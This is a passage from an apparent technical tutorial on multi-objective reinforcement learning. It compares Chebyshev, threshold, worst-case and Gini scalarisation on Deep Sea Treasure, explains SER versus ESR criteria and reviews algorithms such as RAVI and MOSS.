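| 0.135 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 0.150 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

At $\alpha = 1$ the submarine's choice changes gradually with the weight instead of jumping, and a user who wants to make the long trip three times out of four can get close with a weight of 0.135. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the change is so steep that a small error in the weight can still determine which treasure the submarine chooses. At $\alpha = 5$ the weight is easy to set, but the entropy bonus acts as an extra objective that the user didn't ask for. At a weight of 0.150, the submarine chooses the smallest treasure a third of the time, even though the user's weighted sum clearly favours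 the largest.

Lu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in experiments with simulated robots. On a one-legged hopping robot, a larger $\alpha$ made training faster and more consistent across repeated runs, but final performance fell at the largest setting, 0.8. Across four robots, CAPQL's preference-conditioned policy achieved a higher average return over randomly drawn weights than two earlier algorithms based on weighted sums. These experiments support the claim that the bonus stabilises learning, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether a user who wants a particular mixture can find the weight that produces it.

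## Thresholds, targets and worst cases: preferences that are not weighted sums

Some users want the submarine to bring back about 50 units of treasure on a single trip and will not accept a lottery between larger and smaller hauls. No weighted sum gives them that result, so the designer has to use a different scalarisation function. The usual alternatives score a policy by its distance from a target, by the thresholds it meets, by its worst objective, or by how evenly it treats the objectives.

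None of these preferences can be expressed as an ordinary reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward for each state and action can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining objectives only if a weighted sum of the original rewards also produces that order. They require the whole ranking to match because training in complex problems rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters. Making one particular policy optimal is much easier. A designer could give a reward for the treasure worth 50 and nothing for the others, but would have to know beforehand that this was the right treasure.

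### Distance from a target

The Chebyshev function (many papers spell it "Tchebycheff") suits a user who knows what a good result looks like on each objective and does not want any of them to fall far behind. The user states a reference point $\mathbf{p}$, which should be at least as good as anything achievable, and a weight for each objective. Roijers and colleagues give the function as

$$f(\mathbf{V}, \mathbf{w}) = -\max_i\, w_i\,|p_i - V_i| \;-\; \epsilon \sum_i w_i\,|p_i - V_i|,$$

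where $\epsilon$ is a very small positive number. The first term is the largest weighted shortfall, and it almost always decides the ranking.

In Deep Sea Treasure, suppose the designer rescales both objectives to run from 0 to 1 and sets the reference point at (1, 1), which means 124 units of treasure in one step. The trip to the treasure worth 50 falls short by 74 of the 123 units between the smallest and largest treasures, or 0.602. It also takes 13 more steps than the shortest trip, and trip lengths span 18 steps, so its time shortfall is 0.722. With equal weights, the best trip is the one whose larger shortfall is smallest.

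| Treasure | Steps | Treasure shortfall | Time shortfall | Larger shortfall | Treasure weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0 to 0.100 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.992 | 0.111 | 0.992 | 0.100 to 0.183 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.984 | 0.222 | 0.984 | 0.183 to 0.253 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.967 | 0.333 | 0.967 | 0.253 to 0.287 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.943 | 0.389 | 0.943 | 0.287 to 0.320 |
| 16 | 9 | 0.878 | 0.444 | 0.878 | 0.320 to 0.432 |
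| 24 | 13 | 0.813 | 0.667 | 0.813 | 0.432 to 0.470 |
| 50 | 14 | 0.602 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.470 to 0.596 |
| 74 | 17 | 0.407 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.596 to 0.711 |
| 124 | 19 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.711 to 1 |

The treasure worth 50 has the smallest Chebyshev distance, 0.722, although no weighted sum ever selects it. The last column shows that each of the ten treasures is the best for some range of weights. We find the boundaries between these ranges by comparing neighbouring treasures. For example, going on from the treasure worth 24 to the one worth 50 becomes worthwhile when the weighted treasure shortfall of the first equals the weighted time shortfall of the second, so $0.813w = 0.722(1-w)$ and $w \approx 0.470$. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove in general that every policy on the Pareto front has the smallest Chebyshev distance for some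 set of positive weights, whether or not policies may act at random.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, point out that, under mild conditions, the best solution makes all the weighted shortfalls equal. The weights therefore set the ratios between the shortfalls and no longer work as exchange rates. A user who gives treasure twice the weight of time is asking for a treasure shortfall half as large as the time shortfall. The submarine has only ten trips to choose from, so it can match this ratio only roughly.

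What a weight selects also depends on the reference point, so a user who states only weights leaves part of the preference to the designer. In the table, a treasure weight of 0.3 selects the treasure worth 8. If the designer moves the reference point from (1, 1) to (2, 2), every shortfall grows by 1, and the same weight selects the treasure worth 1.

#### Why the formula has a second term

Without the small added sum, the function depends only on the largest weighted shortfall. At a treasure weight of 0.4, the best trip fetches the treasure worth 16 in 9 steps. Its weighted shortfalls are 0.351 for treasure and 0.267 for time. A submarine that wastes two steps has a weighted time shortfall of 0.333, still below 0.351, so it gets the same score. The added sum breaks this tie in favour of the direct route and makes the function strictly increasing, as long as no value exceeds the reference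 point.

Qiu and colleagues call the wasteful trip only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy beats it on every objective at once. They prove that if only one policy minimises the plain Chebyshev distance, that policy is on the Pareto front. If several tie, some may be off it.

#### A coin toss can still win

The result for the treasure worth 50 holds only for deterministic policies. If the submarine may act at random and the user cares about averages, a coin toss between the smallest and largest treasures has a shortfall of 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than the 0.722 for the treasure worth 50. Changing the formula therefore does not prevent random choices from scoring best. The user has to rule them out or ask for a good result on every trip, which leads to a different training problem.

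### A smooth version for gradient training

Neural networks learn by following gradients, and the maximum in the Chebyshev function has a kink wherever the largest shortfall passes from one objective to another. Near a kink, the training steps tend to swing from side to side. Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation,

$$g_\mu(\mathbf{V}, \mathbf{w}) = \mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(p_i - V_i)}{\mu}\right),$$

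which the agent minimises. The number $\mu$ controls the smoothing. With $m$ objectives, the result exceeds the exact maximum by at most $\mu \log m$. When the objectives are convex, getting within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for the version with the kink. Positive weights also guarantee a Pareto-optimal solution, so the smooth version needs no added sum.

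Too much smoothing brings back the problem with weighted sums. Lin and colleagues prove that, on a non-convex front, the smooth function can reach every Pareto-optimal solution only if $\mu$ is small enough. In the rescaled Deep Sea Treasure with equal weights, the limit on $\mu$ is about 0.35. Below it the smooth function selects the treasure worth 50, and above it the two extremes tie for best, as they do under an equally weighted sum. A designer who sets $\mu$ to 1 to speed up training therefore unintentionally changes the preference.

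Lin and colleagues tested the function mainly on supervised learning, where a network learns several tasks from labelled data. On three tasks involving images of rooms, the smooth version improved on separately trained networks by an average of 8.5%. An equally weighted sum improved on them by 0.9%, and the exact Chebyshev function did 5.7% worse than they did. The two Chebyshev versions express nearly the same preference, so the gap between them suggests that the exact version did worse because it was harder to optimise. Researchers have begun to use the smooth version in reinforcement learning too. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preference-conditioned policies that allocate a simulated city's resources, in problems whose fronts are often non-convex or broken into pieces.

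### Thresholds in order of priority

Many people find it easier to say how much is enough than to weigh one objective against another. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) illustrates this with a donkey standing between two plates of food. If the donkey walks to one plate, somebody may steal the other, so it guards both and starves. A sensible compromise is to lose as few plates as possible while eating enough to stay alive.

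Their method, now known as thresholded lexicographic ordering, requires the user to rank the objectives and to give a threshold $c_i$ for each one except the last. It cuts off any value above its threshold, which gives

$$\big(\min(V_1, c_1),\; \dots,\; \min(V_{n-1}, c_{n-1}),\; V_n\big).$$

It then compares two policies on the first entry, moves to the second only if the first entries are equal, and so on. The cut-off lets the lower objectives influence the choice. If treasure came first without a threshold, the submarine would always go for the largest treasure, and time would matter only in choosing between routes to it.

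Suppose the user wants at least 20 units of treasure and then as few steps as possible. The treasures worth 24, 50, 74 and 124 all count as 20, so they tie on the first entry. The submarine therefore goes to the nearest of them, the treasure worth 24, in 13 steps. No weighted sum selects this trip either. The user did not have to rescale anything or state an exchange rate, and any threshold above 16 and up to 24 would have given the same answer.

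However, one more step would have brought back 50 units instead of 24. The extra 26 units don't count in this ordering because 24 already meets the threshold. The ordering therefore suits a user with a real requirement, such as a debt of 20 units to pay. Someone who named 20 as a rough idea of a good haul would probably have preferred the longer trip.

A threshold that is too high causes a different problem. If the user asks for at least 200 units, no trip reaches the threshold, so the cut-off never applies. The submarine then goes for the largest treasure, which takes 19 steps. The user may believe that time still matters, but it only breaks ties.

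Thresholds on averages can give stranger results. If random policies are allowed, the quickest way to average 20 units is to fetch the smallest treasure about 85% of the time and the largest the rest of the time. This takes 3.8 steps on average, but most trips bring back a single unit. The user therefore has to say whether the threshold applies to the average or to every trip.

Thresholds also make the scores non-additive, so the standard learning rules no longer work. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier methods for these orderings as heuristics without guarantees, some of which could fail to reach the goal state. The order of the objectives is also fixed, whereas in some problems the most urgent objective changes with the state.

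### The worst objective, the number of targets met, and fairness

Skalse and Abate list several other rules. One ranks policies by their worst objective:

$$f(\mathbf{V}) = \min_i V_i.$$

Maximising the smallest objective value suits a user who needs a guarantee on every objective, such as a network operator who wants no district to have poor service. The user states no weights, but the objectives must share a meaningful scale. In the original units of Deep Sea Treasure, time is always negative and treasure never is, so time is always the smallest value and the rule selects the smallest treasure. In the rescaled version, the rule selects the treasure worth 50, with values of 0.398 for treasure and 0.278 for time. No other trip has a minimum above 0.187. This matches the Chebyshev result because maximising the smallest value is the same as minimising the largest shortfall from (1, 1).

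Another rule counts the targets that a policy meets:

$$f(\mathbf{V}) = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[V_i \ge c_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The user states one threshold per objective, with no order of priority. The rule suits pass-or-fail requirements, such as the clauses of a service contract that each carry the same penalty.

Counting the targets a policy meets can leave many policies tied. If the targets are at least 20 units of treasure and at most 10 steps, each of the ten direct trips meets exactly one target, so all ten tie. A submarine that wanders for 900 steps before collecting the largest treasure also ties with them. The function is not strictly increasing, so designers who use it need a second rule to break ties.

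#### The Generalised Gini function

When the objectives are the interests of different people, a user may want to favour whoever is worst off without ignoring everyone else. The Generalised Gini function sorts the values from lowest to highest before weighting them:

$$f(\mathbf{V}, \mathbf{w}) = \sum_i w_i\, V_{(i)}, \qquad V_{(1)} \le V_{(2)} \le \dots, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The function gives the largest weight to the lowest value, whichever person it belongs to. Suppose a traffic controller can give two roads benefits of 10 and 2, or 5 each. With weights of 2/3 on the lower value and 1/3 on the higher, the unequal outcome scores 4.67 and the equal one scores 5, so the controller chooses the equal outcome even though its total benefit is lower. With equal weights, the function reduces to an ordinary average, and with all the weight on the lowest value, it becomes the worst-objective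 rule.

The user has to decide how much extra weight the worst-off should get and accept that the objectives are interchangeable. Such functions assume that narrowing the gap between two objectives raises the score if the total stays the same. Roijers and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but one that can greatly reduce the number of policies worth considering. It makes sense for two groups of drivers but is harder to justify for treasure and time, where equality has no obvious meaning. In the rescaled Deep Sea Treasure, the function selects the treasure worth 50 when the weight on the lower value is above about 0.68, and ties the two extremes below that.

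### Eight policies in 2013, three in 2025

Van Moffaert and colleagues brought the Chebyshev function into reinforcement learning in 2013. They used the same Q-learning method as for weighted sums, except that the agent chose the action with the smallest weighted distance from the reference point. They updated this point during training, setting it for each objective to the best value recorded so far plus a constant, which was 4 in Deep Sea Treasure.

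Over the same 11 weightings, in 50 trials of 500 iterations each, Chebyshev scalarisation found eight of the ten optimal policies, while weighted sums found two. The second problem was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. The three objectives are to minimise time, accelerations and reversals. Over 64 weightings, weighted sums found 25 policies that did not dominate one another, and Chebyshev found 38.

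Shah and Jeewa repeated the comparison in 2025 with the same algorithm, the same steps between weights and, in Deep Sea Treasure, the same discount factor and constant. They averaged results over ten trials and added Pareto Q-learning, which stores a set of value vectors for each action and learns many policies in one run. In their second problem, Four-Room, an agent collects three kinds of shapes from a grid, with one objective for each kind.

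| Experiment | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, Deep Sea Treasure (of 10) | 2 | 8 | not tested |
| 2013, Mountain Car | 25 | 38 | not tested |
| 2025, Deep Sea Treasure (of 10) | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2025, Four-Room | 12 | 9 | too large to run |

In Four-Room, weighted sums also had the larger hypervolume, 71.38 against 49. Shah and Jeewa suggest that this is because Chebyshev favours balance between the objectives, while many good solutions in Four-Room concentrate on one kind of shape. Deep Sea Treasure was an unusually favourable test for Chebyshev, because weighted sums miss all eight intermediate treasures. Four-Room's true front is unknown, but the success of weighted sums suggests that they can find much of it.

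Both studies used the same map, so the shape of the front cannot explain the drop from eight policies to three. The difference may come partly from how they counted. The 2013 paper reports an average hypervolume of 938.29 for Chebyshev, based on undiscounted trips. Treasure and steps are whole numbers, so each trial's hypervolume must be too, and a fractional average means the trials differed. Any set of eight of the ten policies that includes the largest treasure would have a hypervolume of at least 977. Some trials must therefore have found fewer than eight policies or missed the largest treasure, and the eight may be a total over several trials. Shah and Jeewa's agents always ended with the smallest and largest treasures, plus a third worth 2, 3 or 74 depending on the run. Pooling their runs would raise the count from three to five.

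Another possible cause is the moving reference point. Suppose an agent could compare whole trips perfectly, with a discount factor of 0.9, a constant of 4 and no rescaling. If "best value" means the best return from the starting square, the 11 weightings select five treasures, worth 1, 5, 16, 50 and 124. But the best Q-value anywhere on the map is 124, for the final step onto the largest treasure. If the reference point uses that value, its treasure entry rises to 128, and every treasure weight from 0.1 upwards selects the largest treasure. That leaves only two policies, the same two that weighted sums find, so the Chebyshev function loses its advantage.

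Training length probably matters too. In Shah and Jeewa's long runs, agents using either formula found good solutions early and lost them later. A study that stops sooner, or collects policies during training, will count more of these solutions.

The nine treasures that Pareto Q-learning found make up the whole front at a discount factor of 0.9, because the one it missed, worth 24, is not on that front. Discounting also helps to explain why Van Moffaert and colleagues' Chebyshev agents almost never fetched that treasure, since no positive weights would have selected it. The researchers instead attributed the result to the 0.1 steps between weights.

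### Should the result depend on the weights?

Van Moffaert and colleagues see it as an advantage that Chebyshev scalarisation depends less on the weights than a weighted sum does. With a weight of 0.6 on treasure and 0.4 on time, weighted sums always led to the largest treasure, while Chebyshev produced six different optimal policies. They had in mind a robot that cannot be retrained for every new weighting and would benefit from a choice of varied policies.

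For a user who wants one policy, those six results are a defect, because at most one of the six treasures can best match the user's stated preference, apart from exact ties. In a deterministic environment, a fully trained agent that always takes its preferred action makes the same trip every time. The variety must therefore have come from differences between trials, changes during training or leftover exploration, none of which the user controls.

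Being less sensitive to the weights is an advantage in one respect. In Mountain Car, agents using weighted sums escaped the valley within 500 steps under only a small share of the weightings, while Chebyshev agents did so under most of them. Every user wants the car to escape, so it is good if escaping does not depend on the exact weights, although the trade-off between time and accelerations should.

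Qiu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2013 paper. They favour the Chebyshev function because its results follow the weights more closely. Deep Sea Treasure with random policies shows what they mean. A weighted sum cannot single out any one lottery between the smallest and largest treasures. Under the rescaled Chebyshev function, a lottery that picks the largest treasure with probability $p$ has shortfalls of $1-p$ and $p$. The best lottery makes the weighted shortfalls equal:

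$$w(1-p) = (1-w)\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = w.$$

A user who sets the treasure weight to 0.75 gets the largest treasure on three trips out of four, and a small error in the weight changes the result only slightly. Qiu and colleagues give learning algorithms with guarantees for stochastic policies, but leave efficient algorithms for deterministic policies as an open question.

The two papers disagree partly because they measure different things. Van Moffaert and colleagues counted the good policies a learning agent found, while Qiu and colleagues studied which policy is optimal for given weights. A count of policies cannot show whether users got the trade-off they asked for. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an "ordering score" to their benchmark, which measures how consistently the outcomes follow the stated preferences. When they gave their agent a network designed for graphs, it covered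 much more of the front on large problems, but its results matched the preferences for individual objectives less well.

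## Training a policy when the preference is not a weighted sum

When the preference is a weighted sum, the designer can use any standard algorithm. These algorithms rely on adding up scores step by step, so they cannot be applied directly to Chebyshev distances, thresholds or worst-case rules, where the scores of individual steps do not add up to the score of the whole episode.

### Why the Bellman equation fails

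Roijers and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step example that uses the Chebyshev function. An agent receives rewards of (0, 3) and then (3, 0), without discounting. The reference point is (3, 3), both weights are 0.5, and the small constant $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The total reward equals the reference point, so the policy scores 0. If a program instead scores each step separately, each step falls short by 3 on one objective, which subtracts 1.5 for the largest weighted shortfall and 0.015 for $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weighted shortfalls. The two scores then add up to −3.03.

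The error can also reverse the ranking of policies. A second policy that earns (1, 1) twice has a total of (2, 2), which is worse than the first policy's total on both objectives. But scored step by step, it gets −1.02 twice, or −2.04, which beats the first policy's −3.03. An agent trained on the step-by-step scores would therefore choose a dominated policy, although the Chebyshev function never ranks one first here when applied to the totals.

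The Bellman equation assumes that the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. With a non-linear scalarisation function, it can depend on the rewards the agent has already collected. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the user cares only about the smaller of two totals, and the agent must choose between a reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), because the smaller total is then 7 instead of 3. If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), which makes the smaller total 5 instead of 4.

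The same thing happens in Deep Sea Treasure if treasure is worthless to the user after step 15. When the submarine is directly above the treasure worth 24, it can move down and take it on the next step, or go around the corner and take the one worth 50 a step later. After 12 steps, it should choose the 50, which it will reach on step 14. If it has wasted two steps on the way, it should take the 24, because it wouldn't reach the 50 until step 16. The square is the same in both cases, so a policy based only on the square will get one of them wrong.

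Even without a deadline, the best deterministic policy may need to change its action over time. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example by White (1982) with a single state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always taking the third action gives a discounted total of (10, 10) at a discount factor of 0.9. Alternating between the first two gives about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both objectives.

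### Good on average, or good every time

A non-linear function also forces a choice that a weighted sum allows the designer to ignore. If $\mathbf{R}$ is the total reward vector of one episode, the designer can average the totals first and then apply the function, or apply it to each episode and then average:

$$\text{SER:}\quad f\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{R}]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR:}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[f(\mathbf{R})\big]$$

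SER stands for scalarised expected returns and ESR for expected scalarised returns. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that expectation and a non-linear function do not commute, so SER and ESR can have different optimal policies. The two criteria always agree for weighted sums, and also when both the environment and the policy are deterministic, since every episode then has the same outcome.

Suppose a user needs at least 20 units of treasure within 15 steps. The coin toss between the nearest and farthest treasures averages 62.5 units in 10 steps, so it meets both requirements under SER. The direct trip to the treasure worth 50 takes 14 steps and meets them too, but the coin toss is better on both averages. But each coin-toss trip yields either 1 unit, which is too little, or 124 units after 19 steps, which is too late. If a successful trip is worth 1 and a failure 0, the coin toss scores 0 under ESR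 and the direct trip scores 1.

The right criterion depends on whether the user cares about the average over many runs or the outcome of a single run. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos a day and cares about its average power use and speed, so SER is appropriate. ESR suits a patient who goes through a treatment once and cares about that one outcome. According to Hayes and colleagues, a commuter may want to balance time and cost either over many journeys or within each one, and needs a different method in each case.

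A high SER does not guarantee a high ESR, or the reverse. For concave functions, which reward balance or penalise risk, a policy's SER is always at least as high as its ESR. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, point out that a policy that does well on one objective or the other, but never on both in the same episode, can be optimal under SER and have an ESR of zero.

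A third option, from Mertens and colleagues, is to score each step separately and sum the scores. This is correct when the harm or benefit occurs at each moment, though it was a mistake in the Chebyshev example. In a car, one hard collision can injure someone in a way that many light bumps do not. This case needs no special algorithm, because the scores are ordinary rewards.

### The limits of redesigning the reward

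Skalse and Abate's theorem limits ordinary rewards to weighted sums, so no single reward can capture a non-linear preference over average returns unless the non-linearity has no effect. A worst-objective rule, for example, reduces to an ordinary reward if the same objective is the lowest under every policy.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for single episodes. If a new reward ranks all conceivable episodes in the same order as the old one, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the new return must equal the old return multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. This change does not affect attitudes to risk. An agent that prefers a 50% chance of 11 units to a certain 5 will still prefer it, though a cautious user might want the opposite.

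The result covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that a given environment makes impossible, so a designer can sometimes find a scalar reward that works in a particular environment. In Deep Sea Treasure, for example, each trip collects only one treasure, so rewarding the agent with the logarithm of the treasure's value instead of the value itself makes it properly cautious. This would fail if the submarine could collect several treasures, because the logarithms of their values would not add up to the logarithm of the total value.

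Both theorems also hold the set of states fixed. If the state includes a record of the rewards the agent has already earned, an ordinary scalar reward can express many more preferences.

### Unmodified Q-learning

The simplest approach is to ignore the problem and apply the non-linear function to the agent's separate Q-values whenever it chooses an action, as Van Moffaert and colleagues' Chebyshev agents did. Roijers and colleagues regard such methods as heuristics, or as suitable only for restricted problems, because they can converge to a poor policy or fail to converge at all.

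Issabekov and Vamplew (2012), whose experiments Roijers and colleagues summarise, found that thresholded lexicographic ordering can fail to reach a suitable policy if an objective with a threshold earns rewards before the end of the episode. A threshold on treasure avoids this problem in Deep Sea Treasure because the agent receives treasure only at the end. From any square, the Q-value for treasure equals the total for the whole episode, so the agent can compare it directly with the threshold.

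A threshold on time is different because the agent's Q-values include only the steps still to come. Suppose the user wants as much treasure as possible within 15 steps, which means the treasure worth 50. Once the submarine is four steps from the start, the largest treasure is 15 steps away and seems to be within the limit, so from there onwards the agent always heads for it, even though the whole trip would take 19 steps.

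The error then spreads backwards to squares closer to the start. There, the agent's Q-values correctly show that going further out leads to a trip of more than 15 steps, because the agent will head for the largest treasure once it gets there. The only treasures it can collect without passing through those outer squares are worth 1 and 2, so with exact Q-values and ties broken in favour of shorter routes, it fetches the treasure worth 2 in three steps. More training cannot help, because the Q-values are already accurate for the policy the agent follows.

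#### One agent per objective

Another heuristic gives each objective its own learning agent. Each agent recommends an action, and the system follows one of the recommendations. In the simplest version, it follows the agent with the highest Q-value. In W-learning, which Humphrys proposed in 1996, it follows the agent that would lose most if the others overruled it.

According to Roijers and colleagues, Russell and Zimdars (2003) identified a basic weakness of this design. Suppose three actions are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (8, 8). One agent recommends the first action and the other the second, so the switch can never choose (8, 8), although most users would consider it the best compromise.

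Switching between agents causes another problem, because each agent's Q-values estimate the return if that agent stays in control, but another agent may take over on the next step. The combined behaviour can then be bad for every objective. For example, a submarine might set out for a distant treasure and turn back halfway. Roijers and colleagues warn that such a policy can perform arbitrarily poorly.

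### Adding the reward so far to the state

If the right action depends on past rewards, the agent can keep track of them. Roijers and colleagues describe two ways of doing this, which Geibel (2006) proposed for problems with thresholds. In the first, the agent adds the rewards collected so far to its Q-values before choosing an action, so it compares actions by their totals for the whole episode. But it stores the Q-values by state alone, and because it may act differently each time it visits a state, the Q-values for that state may never converge. In the second, the rewards so far become part of the state. This method converges to the correct policy but learns slowly, because there are many more states.

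For ESR, the larger state makes the problem an ordinary one. The agent receives nothing during the episode and gets the utility of its total reward at the end. Peng and colleagues write the corresponding Bellman equation for episodes of fixed length. Without discounting, it is

$$V(s, \mathbf{c}, t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\; V\big(s',\; \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{r}(s,a),\; t-1\big), \qquad V(s, \mathbf{c}, 0) = f(\mathbf{c}),$$

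where $\mathbf{c}$ is the reward collected so far and $t$ is the number of steps left. The function $f$ appears only at the end, when the total is complete. The values in the recursion are average utilities, which are single numbers and can be averaged safely. A table of average reward vectors would not work, because it would record the coin toss as 62.5 units in 10 steps, an outcome that no trip ever has.

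The extra memory is modest in Deep Sea Treasure. For the user with a 15-step limit, the agent only has to track how many steps it has taken, from 0 to 15, or that it has passed the limit. That makes 17 possibilities for each of the 60 squares, which raises the number of state-action pairs from 240 to about 4,080. The submarine can then distinguish between arriving above the treasure worth 24 on time and arriving late, and it chooses correctly in both cases.

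#### A guarantee, and its price

With several objectives and fractional rewards, the number of possible totals quickly becomes unmanageable. Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), an algorithm by Peng and colleagues, therefore rounds each total down to a multiple of a fixed step $\alpha$ and solves the recursion backwards from the end of the episode. Peng and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is small enough, the resulting policy's expected utility is within any chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

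The proof requires finitely many states and actions, deterministic rewards between 0 and 1, and a utility function without jumps. More precisely, for every $\varepsilon$ there must be a distance $\delta$ such that two reward totals closer than $\delta$ always differ in utility by less than $\varepsilon$. A user for whom 20 units are enough but 19.99 are worthless violates this condition. The algorithm can still run for this user, but without the guarantee.

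With $d$ objectives and episodes of $N$ steps, the running time is of the order of

$$|S|^2\,|A|\left(\frac{d\,N^2}{\delta}\right)^{d},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Considering every possible history separately would take time exponential in the length of the episode, so this is a great improvement. But the number of objectives is in the exponent. Doubling the length of the episode multiplies the running time by 16 with two objectives and by 1,024 with five. RAVI also needs a model of the environment. Peng and colleagues describe an extension that learns the model by exploring, with a similar guarantee, but they did not test it.

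RAVI was tested on a taxi that serves several queues of passengers on a 15 × 15 grid for 100 steps, with one objective per queue. One utility function was the geometric mean of the queues' rewards, which is zero if any queue gets nothing. Another was the reward of the worst-served queue. RAVI was compared with two methods that switch between the best policies for each queue at fixed intervals, a version of Q-learning that takes past rewards into account, and a method that maximises an equally weighted sum of the rewards.

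| Queues | Utility function | RAVI | Best rival | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Geometric mean | 7.56 | 6.41 | 0 |
| 5 | Geometric mean | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 |
| 2 | Worst-served queue | 3.00 | 4.07 | 0 |
| 5 | Worst-served queue | 1.70 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum always left at least one queue unserved. RAVI's lead was largest with five queues, where switching at fixed intervals failed. With two queues and the worst-served rule, however, one of the switching methods clearly beat RAVI, so RAVI's policy cannot have been optimal. Peng and colleagues used a rounding step of 1, far coarser than the proof requires, so the guarantee did not cover these runs. The taxi's moves were also deterministic, so the results give little evidence of how the method performs when moves have random outcomes.

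### Space Traders: when the agent needs to know about other episodes

A record of past rewards is enough for ESR, where each episode counts separately, but not for SER in an environment with chance events. Under SER, whether a policy meets a requirement on average depends partly on episodes that went differently from the current one. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with a small game called Space Traders.

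In the game, a spaceship delivers goods to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg it can travel indirectly, which is slow but safe, directly, which succeeds 90% of the time, or by teleport, which takes no time and succeeds 85% of the time. The user wants an average success rate of at least 88% and, subject to that, the shortest average time. Only deterministic policies count, which leaves nine. The five with the highest success rates are:

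| Outward leg | Return leg | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22.0 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Indirect | Teleport | 85% | 12.0 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 |

The best policy that meets the requirement is to go out directly and return indirectly. However, once the agent reaches the other planet, it always returns directly, because that route is faster and its 90% success rate from there satisfies the threshold. Only the indirect outward route then keeps the overall success rate above 88%, so the agent's average time is 19.9 instead of 14.5. To choose correctly, the agent would have to account for the 10% of direct outward trips that never arrive, but the rewards from an episode that did arrive contain no information about those failures.

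Ding and colleagues ran each method 20 times for 20,000 episodes. Their baseline, Q-learning with the expected reward so far added to the state, found the best policy in one run. When they gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, which removes most of the random fluctuation in the Q-values, it learned the 19.9 policy in all 20 runs. The baseline's errors therefore came mainly from its decision rule, and noise had occasionally hidden this.

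They then tried three remedies. The first gave a reward of −1 for every failure, so that the direct outward leg would add a negative value to the agent's record. The second, called MOSS, had the agent estimate how often it reached each state and how the episodes that missed that state turned out, and use both estimates to choose its actions. The third made the agent choose one of the nine complete policies at the start of each episode and follow it throughout. An earlier version with the same title (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) gives more of the results for a constant learning rate.

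| Method | Correct runs of 20, learning rate reduced to zero | Correct runs of 20, constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty for failure | 20 | 10 |
| MOSS | 20 | 15 |
| Choice of a complete policy | 20 | 14 |

Two of the remedies failed after small changes to the game. When Ding and colleagues added a stop on the direct outward route, which delayed the failure signal, the penalty method failed in all 20 runs. When they swapped the travel times of the two legs, MOSS failed in all 20, because its estimates included failures that happened only while the agent was exploring. Choosing a complete policy still worked in all 20 runs of the first variant and 19 of the second. However, the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is nine in Space Traders but about 10³⁶ in Deep Sea Treasure. The method is therefore mainly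 useful for showing that step-by-step decisions caused the problem.

The constant learning rate reveals a separate weakness. The policy of teleporting out and returning indirectly succeeds 85% of the time. If the agent overestimates this by three percentage points, the policy seems to meet the threshold, and its short travel time makes it look best. A small estimation error in ordinary Q-learning can only make the agent prefer a slightly worse action, but with a threshold it can make the agent prefer one that the user considers unacceptable. Ding and colleagues expect larger problems with neural networks because their approximations add further errors.

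### Mixing and steering between simpler policies

For SER, the designer can also avoid non-linear learning. The agent learns several policies with ordinary weighted sums, and a separate rule combines them to suit the non-linear preference. Vamplew and colleagues (2009) proposed choosing one of the policies at random at the start of each episode. Random choice makes every point on the straight lines between the policies' average returns achievable, so these mixtures can reach any point on the front for stochastic policies.

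The lottery that averages 20 units of treasure in 3.8 steps is a mixture of this kind. Training with weighted sums produces one policy that goes to the smallest treasure and another that goes to the largest, and the submarine picks one of them at random at the start of each trip. If it picked again at every step, it would wander between the two routes.

Under ESR, a mixture of policies can never do better than its best component, because its expected utility is the average of its components' expected utilities. The user who needs 20 units within 15 steps gets no utility from the smallest or the largest treasure, and so gets none from any mixture of the two.

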